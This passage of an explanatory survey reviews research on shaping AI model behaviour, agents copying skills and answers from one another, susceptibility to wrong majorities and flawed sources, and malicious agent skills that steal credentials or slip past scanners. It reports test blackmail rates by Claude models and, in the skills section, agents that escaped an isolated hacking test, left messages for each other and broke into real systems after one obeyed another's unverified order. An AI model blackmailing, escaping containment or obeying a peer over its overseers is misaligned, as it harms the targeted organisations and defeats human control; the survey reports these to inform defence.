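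Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behaved well. In one experiment, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later training with rewards. But the datasets differed in quality and variety as well as in how much they explained, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of explaining reasons. Most of the experiments used only two kinds of Claude model.

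Later that year, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This less encouraging assessment is compatible with the earlier account, since training on scenarios like the test also generalized poorly. The advice experiment shows that good behaviour can carry over to very different situations, but not that it usually does.

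Results from OpenAI are also mixed. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI gave much the same results in realistic tests as training it on documents about misbehaving AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a model that improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks after OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations. Rewards for health conversations alone also reduced cheating and deception elsewhere. The two results don't contradict each other, because the second model learned from rewards for its own answers and not by copying documents.

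### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost | What the developer must know | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A line of text in front of the examples | A rough description of the fault | Similar or even opposite prompts bring the fault back |
| Preventative steering | Access to the model's internal activity, and examples with and without the trait | A description that can produce the trait | Part of the fault remains, and refusals of harmful requests may change |
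| Gradient routing | Control over how each part of the network learns | Which examples or tokens contain the fault | Unmarked faults stay, and skills in marked text may go |
| Training on reasons | Many carefully written and revised answers | The principles the model should follow | Good behaviour may not carry over to new situations |

Developers who fine-tune a model through another company's service usually can't access its internal activity or control how its parts learn. They can still change the training text, so they can use inoculation and written reasons. Inoculation takes little effort, so it is worth trying first, as long as developers then test the model with prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, including ones with the opposite meaning.

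The choice is harder when nobody knows what the fault is, as in subliminal learning. Tan and colleagues found early evidence that inoculation can reduce subliminal learning too, but the developer would have to guess the trait or identify it with a method such as SALVE. Training on reasons doesn't require a list of faults, though the experiments so far have not tested it against a hidden trait.

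## AI agents that copy one another while they work

Inoculation prompting, preventative steering and gradient routing all act during training, but agents can still copy one another after training by reading each other's skill files. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) tested whether agents with separate tasks and rewards learn more when they can watch one another than when they work alone.

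### A copying tournament for language models

The first experiment adapted the 2010 tournament in which the best strategies had learned almost entirely by copying. Ten agents played a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds. Each arm had a fixed average payoff, but individual payoffs varied. In every round, an agent could see which arm a peer had just pulled and the payoff before pulling an arm itself, whereas in 2010 watching a peer had used up the round. Deciding whom to watch and which arm to pull both drew on one allowance of 4,096 tokens, and an agent that ran out before choosing an arm received no payoff.

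The researchers first used simple algorithms to check that copying helped in this game. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff, which is larger for arms tried less often, and pulls the arm with the highest total. A social version applies the rule twice, first to decide whether to watch a peer and which one, then to choose an arm. Over 100 rounds, it earned about 26 points more than the solo version, mainly because it found good arms sooner. The advantage remained when payoffs changed every 25 rounds, but was weaker when they changed every 10.

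Three language models gained much less from the same opportunity.

| Model | Change in total reward when agents could watch peers | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% |

Jha and colleagues ran only eight simulated environments per model. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the drop in reward per token for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, was statistically significant. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much as before but used more tokens. When they compared social and solo groups that had used the same number of tokens, Jha and colleagues found no reliable difference for any of the three models.

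Bad choices of what to copy do not explain this. In 93.2% of comparable cases, the arm a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than any it had found itself. The researchers identified two other faults. Once agents could see peers doing well, they settled on the same few arms and stopped trying the rest, so the group found fewer good arms to copy. This is how Rogers' paradox arises. Agents also spent too long thinking about whom to watch. Qwen's agents pulled an arm in 98.1% of rounds when they worked alone, but in only 81.0% when they could watch others.

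Jha and colleagues then corrected each fault. To stop agents running out of tokens, they reserved half of the token allowance for choosing an arm. Qwen's agents then almost always chose one. To keep the search wide, they blocked watching in a random 15% of turns and made the agent pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS groups then tried one or two more arms on average. Neither change made social learners reliably better than solo learners who got the same treatment. Ministral's social learners improved when they had to search, but its solo learners improved more.

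Forced search gives a group more to copy, but an agent still has to judge whether a peer's find is better than its own and decide when to stop searching. The UCB rule does this by counting how often it has tried each arm. The language models had the same information but used it less well.

### Copying a position instead of a success

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, found a related weakness in a search game that people had played in an earlier study. Sixteen agents had 15 rounds to look for the highest point on a hidden landscape of 101 by 101 squares. Each could see the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The researchers counted an agent as copying if it chose a square within a distance of three of a neighbour's previous choice. They also calculated the correlation between each player's copying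 rate and payoff, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Player | Copying rate | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
| Bayesian search algorithms | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |
| Language model, ordinary prompt | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model, told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 |

All the language-model agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B. With the ordinary prompt, they chose the exact centre of the grid on 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so they had almost nothing to learn from one another in the first round. Adding a sentence that told agents to pick their first square at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, more than three times the effect of changing who could see whom. With that sentence, groups came within a point of the summit in 62% to 76% of games, compared with 25% to 54% with the ordinary prompt and 91% to 99% for the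 Bayesian algorithms.

The copying measure is crude. It counts two agents that reach the same place independently as copying, and it probably makes agents that all start at the centre look more imitative than they are. People also played on different landscapes. But the gap in how strongly copying was associated with payoff is large, and it fits Jha and colleagues' observation that agents crowded together before they had searched enough.

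### What changes when agents can improve what they copy

In the second half of their study, Jha and colleagues had agents work with skill files, which can be improved, unlike the arms of a bandit. Each answer to a task had to meet several requirements that a program could check. Agents worked in groups of five, all starting with the same skill file. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill, test one again, leave its collection alone, or copy the skill a peer had just used, along with that skill's score. A separate program, OpenEvolve, proposed the revisions and tested each on 100 training tasks. The researchers measured progress on 200 other tasks, with six groups in each condition.

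They distinguish learning more efficiently from learning more effectively. Suppose a lone agent reaches 50% accuracy after 1 million tokens, 60% after 2 million and 62% after 3 million. A social agent that stops at 60% after 2 million tokens gets more accuracy per token than the lone agent does over all 3 million. But the lone agent also reached 60% after 2 million, so the social agent saved tokens by stopping earlier and did not learn more effectively.

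By the stricter test, copying gave neither model a clear advantage. At equal cost, groups that could copy scored 0.1 percentage points higher with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.0 point higher with GLM-5.3-Flash, and chance could explain both differences. Copying did change how the groups learned. GLM agents copied in 8% of rounds, mostly early, and were 1.3 points more accurate over the whole run than solo agents, which had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS agents copied in 36% of rounds and used a third fewer tokens. Part of that saving came from the design, because a copied skill already had a score, whereas a new revision needed 100 test runs to get one.

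To test whether GLM agents benefited from copying early, the researchers gave each agent exactly four chances to copy, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the run. GLM agents that spread out their copying finished 2.4 points above those that copied early and 3.0 above solo agents. Early copiers often got the original skill file back, because their peers had not yet had time to improve it. Of the skills they copied, 79% differed from the original, compared with 96% when copying was spread out.

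Agents did build on one another's skills. By the end, 83% of the skills in use in GPT-OSS groups and 57% in GLM groups had been revised by one agent, then copied and revised again by another. But these skills came from few starting points. Jha and colleagues counted skills as one lineage if they descended from the same first revision of the original file. The five skills in a GPT-OSS group came from one lineage on average, compared with 4.8 when agents worked alone. GLM groups kept 2.3 lineages out of a possible five.

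An agent that tests a skill by checking whether its four peers use something similar would therefore learn almost nothing, because all of them may be repeating one discovery. If that discovery contained a flaw, the whole group could copy it. The experiment did not include harmful skills, so it doesn't show how often agents would notice and remove such a flaw.

Simple rules worked well for deciding when to copy. Groups that decided by the UCB rule or at random used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than OpenEvolve working alone, and their final accuracy was within about a point of OpenEvolve's. Choosing peers with UCB was not clearly better than choosing them at random, perhaps because copying had already made the peers' skills nearly identical. The evidence covers two models and one kind of task, and every agent in a group ran the same model. Groups that mix models might keep more variety.

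### Whose answers models follow

Whether an agent accepts a peer's answer depends partly on how hard it finds the question. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) cite several studies in which models gave in to a wrong majority more often on difficult tasks and when the models were unsure. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions on three tasks, sometimes adding that nine experts or nine other language models had all given the same answer. The table shows, for each task, how often the models were wrong when that answer was wrong.

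| Task | Wrong without advice (range over four models) | Wrong after nine models gave the wrong answer | Wrong after nine human experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16% | 37% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 4–11% | 16% | 39% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 39% | 64% |

The models were wrong most often on moral questions, but this was also true without any advice, so the last column overstates how much more persuadable they were on those questions. The effect of the advice's source is clearer. Attributing the advice to "experts" added at least 20 points to the error rate in every task. When an expert and another language model disagreed and the tested model changed its answer, it adopted the expert's answer in 81% to 95% of cases.

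Soffer and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They gave 12 open models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabelled, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labelled as human participants. The rates for unlabelled and human-labelled peers were not reliably different.

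The two studies agree better than their titles suggest. The humans in Soffer and colleagues' study were ordinary participants, and Bajaj and Tiganj found no special trust in ordinary humans either. Their models gave the answers of "friends" about as much weight as those of other language models. When a friend and another model disagreed, models that changed their answer moved towards the other model's more often than the friend's. Claims of expertise swayed them instead. Soffer and colleagues also told each model that it belonged to a group, which Bajaj and Tiganj did not do.

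Even when the groups were meaningless, models assigned to a blue group followed a wrong blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong green majority only 4.2% of the time. In Asch's line-judging experiments with people, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But when one peer from the other group gave the right answer, the models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, at 21.4% on average across the kinds of group tested.

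When the models reasoned before answering, they followed an unlabelled wrong majority only 6.7% of the time, and most of the differences between groups disappeared. This is reassuring for agents that reason at length, but Soffer and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct majority. Safety labels remained risky. Without reasoning, models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time if its members were labelled "safety-aligned" and 6.2% if they had the opposite label, and an attacker can add such a label as easily as an honest agent can.

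### Recognising a bad source and following it anyway

A model may fail to reject bad information because it can't detect the flaws, or because it can detect them but doesn't take them into account. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found strong evidence of the second problem. They showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates, and asked each model for a single estimate. One source disagreed with the rest and sometimes backed its estimate with impossible statistics. For example, it reported a customer retention rate with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers. A sample of that size would give an interval of roughly 73.3% to 76.7%, and an interval as narrow as the one reported would require about 8 million customers.

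When the researchers showed the customer claim alone and asked for a statistical review, each model identified the exact flaw at least 95% of the time. Five of the six models usually caught an impossible correlation in a public health example, but none caught an impossible probability in a marketing example more than 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim under these instructions, so the useful measure is whether they named the right flaw.

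When the claim came from one of four sources, the models largely ignored such flaws. Pradhan and Goley scored each source's influence from 0, when the model followed the other sources, to 1, when it followed the dissenter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the dissenter scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Across all models, impossible statistics added about three quarters as much influence as valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible range of customers in 29% of its written reasoning, but still endorsed the source in about half of those cases.

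Some models use information about sources much better than others. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models cases in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. The second record is no better than guessing, so a model with no other information should follow the first source. The researchers swapped the records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

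| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

As in Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, models that could rank the sources did not always act on the ranking. Sensitivity to one kind of evidence also didn't guarantee sensitivity to another, since GPT-5.4 mostly ignored track records but was very sensitive to whether two reports came from separate observations. Qwen3.5-27B changed its choices by only 6 points when a second speaker passed on the same observation, but by a further 59 when the second speaker had made a separate observation. Some models can therefore discount copied testimony, at least when the text makes clear where each report came from.

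### Tests of vigilance and attempts to improve it

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the same gap in tasks closer to an agent's work. Six models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best offer from online listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5, which had the right answer, gave them either helpful or malicious advice. The models solved about 71% of tasks without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with malicious advice.

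When asked, the models could usually distinguish helpful suggestions from malicious ones, rating their value at 0.54 and −0.47 on average on a scale from −1 to 1. So the researchers built a harness, a program that controls how the model makes each decision. It prompts the model with three questions in separate conversations: what the adviser is suggesting, how good that action would be, and what the model would do without advice. The last two conversations leave out the adviser's arguments.

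The harness keeps a trust score for the adviser. If trust starts at 0.5 and the model rates the first suggestion at v, then by the researchers' formulas the new score is

0.5 + v|v|/4.

When the suggestion differs from the model's own choice, the agent follows the adviser only if this score is higher than the model's estimated success rate. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, v must be above about 0.89, well above the 0.54 of an average helpful suggestion.

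| | Solved with helpful advice | Solved with malicious advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91% | 31% |
| Warning that advice may be manipulative | 76% | 49% |
| Harness | 74% | 67% |

By these averages, agents solve more tasks with the harness than without protection if more than about a third of the advice is malicious. If malicious advice is rarer, the harness is worth using only where a bad decision does much more damage than an ordinary failure. Results with the harness are also close to the 71% that the models achieved with no advice, so it protects agents largely by making them ignore the adviser. The study used only 24 tasks, and its adviser knew every answer, which made its advice unusually useful when it was helping and dangerous when it was malicious.

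Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, designed a test that separates good judgement from stubbornness. Simulated users, not fellow agents, challenged seven models on questions they had answered correctly and on others they had got wrong. If H is how often a model gives way when the user is right and F is how often it does so when the user is wrong, its ability to discriminate is

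z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A model that gives way equally often in both cases scores 0, however stubborn it is. One that gives way to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones scores about 1.7. The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, and the Ministral and DeepSeek models below 0.9. Llama 3.3 gave way nearly every time in both cases, so the researchers could not estimate its score reliably.

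When users cited a textbook that the model could not look up, five of the seven models gave way more readily, and four of them became worse at telling correct users from wrong ones. More forceful wording had little effect. Basta and colleagues then told three models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that held up on a second look. When users claimed authority, this instruction cut how often Llama gave way to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of correct users also fell, from 99% to 38%. Only Llama became better at telling the two apart, partly because it had been giving way to almost everyone before. GPT-6 Luna simply gave way less often.

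Other instructions had mixed results too. Zhang and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models a restatement of the relevant facts, arranged by source, and a rule for weighing evidence. The effect of swapping track records rose from under 5 points to about 65, but with the same treatment, track records still had almost no effect on a 9-billion-parameter model. Pradhan and Goley tested a checklist of the exact flaws to look for, which an operator would seldom know in advance. It lowered the influence of impossible statistics on Opus from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also lowered the influence of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. They describe this as blanket scepticism, though the larger drop for impossible statistics suggests that Opus became somewhat more selective. Impossible statistics influenced three other models about as much as before, or more.

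The difference between the tasks helps explain these results. Zhang and colleagues stated each source's record outright, so the models only had to use it. The models Pradhan and Goley tested had to find a flaw, remember it and discount the source while combining four reports. Splitting up the job, as the harness does, helps because models judge a claim better when they see it alone.

None of these experiments trained a model to be more vigilant, but Pradhan and Goley did examine the effects of existing training. They found that rewarding answers that a program can check made models better at recognising whether a method was suitable, but not at checking the numbers. They suggest including examples with false premises in training, so that models are rewarded for checking premises.

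Models that give way in an argument don't always go on to act harmfully. Basta and colleagues also had the models work as customer-support agents that could change an account only after the system confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, including Llama, which had abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. The agents could rely on the system's confirmation instead of judging whether the customer was honest.

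### Harmful skills that have reached agents

An agent reads a skill as instructions for its own work, so whoever writes a harmful one doesn't have to persuade the agent. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) reports that one marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills within months of the format appearing in late 2025. Most came from the community, and nobody vetted them. Once installed, a skill runs with the agent's privileges, which may include access to private files and passwords.

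In February 2026, VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, reported harmful skills for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. A single account had published more than 300 of them, disguised as useful tools such as a finance add-on, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. The marketplace then began scanning every new skill and rescanning all active ones daily. Help Net Security describes a campaign of about the same size, called ClawHavoc, which may be the same episode. By October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) drew on an analysis of 35,878 skills.

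In August, security researchers at Zenity Labs found a slower campaign on another registry, skills.sh. Attackers had published harmless lookalikes of existing skills, waited for downloads to build up, and then changed the lookalikes to steal passwords and other credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million installs of one family of these skills. That figure counts installs, not separate users, and Zenity could not say how many people the attack harmed. The registry's owner removed the skills, but installed copies stayed harmful until users deleted them.

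A learner that treats popularity as a sign of quality is especially vulnerable to this method, because the popularity was real and only the content changed. Skills can also spread widely before anyone has good reason to trust them. In June, the security firm AIR published a harmless fake skill as a test. It reached 26,000 agents by the firm's own count, according to Constantin (2026) in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

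Robinson and colleagues describe a case in which one agent passed instructions directly to another. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Several agents found a way to leave messages for one another, escaped the environment, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. But after another agent posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as authorisation and ran unauthorised code. The second agent had no authority to give the order, and the first obeyed only because it did not check who had sent it.

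### What an operator can check, and at what cost

An operator can check a skill before an agent adopts it, and limit the damage if the checks fail.

| Check | What it can reveal or prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm who published the skill and what it descends from | Impostors, and several copies of one discovery | Someone has to keep records, and good skills from unknown authors lose out |
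| Scan the files | Harmful code or instructions of a familiar kind | Very little, but disguised harm gets through |
| Run the skill in a sandbox | Theft or damage during the run | A full run for every version, and some false alarms |
| Test it on the operator's own tasks | Skills that don't help | Many runs, which use up part of what copying saved |
| Freeze the approved version | Harmful changes made later | Fixes and improvements wait for a new round of checks |
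| Limit what the agent may do | Damage from a harmful skill that passed every check | The agent can do less, or has to wait for a person's approval |

Scanning a skill takes little effort, so it makes sense to start there, but a clean result is weak evidence that the skill is safe. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology disguised known harmful skills and got most of them past most of the scanners they tried.

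The same team built a tool that runs a skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and monitors its behavior. Help Net Security reports that the tool caught 97% of attacks planted for the test and 87% of real harmful skills, and wrongly flagged about 2% of safe ones. If 100 out of 10,000 skills were harmful, a tool with the 87% detection rate would catch 87 and miss 13, and it would also flag about 198 safe skills. More than two thirds of its warnings would be false, so someone would have to review them or the operator would lose some safe skills.

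Neither kind of check shows whether a skill works well. To find out, the operator has to try it on tasks whose results can be checked, and small tests can mislead. Suppose the current skill succeeds 70% of the time and a new one 73%. If the operator tries each on 100 different tasks, the new skill will look worse about a third of the time. With 1,000 tasks each, this happens about 7% of the time. Testing both skills on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. An operator with many agents can run the test once and share the result, but any mistake in the test then affects every agent.

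The skills.sh case shows why approval should apply to one exact version of a skill. The operator can record a digital fingerprint of the files and block any version that doesn't match. This delays updates, which matters most when an update fixes a security flaw.

When agents share answers as well as skills, Soffer and colleagues recommend asking each agent for its own judgement before showing it the others' answers, which takes one extra model call per agent. They also advise operators to verify identities and credentials from outside the conversation. An agent should not accept a sender's claim to be a supervisor until the system confirms it, just as the customer-support agents waited for confirmation before changing an account.
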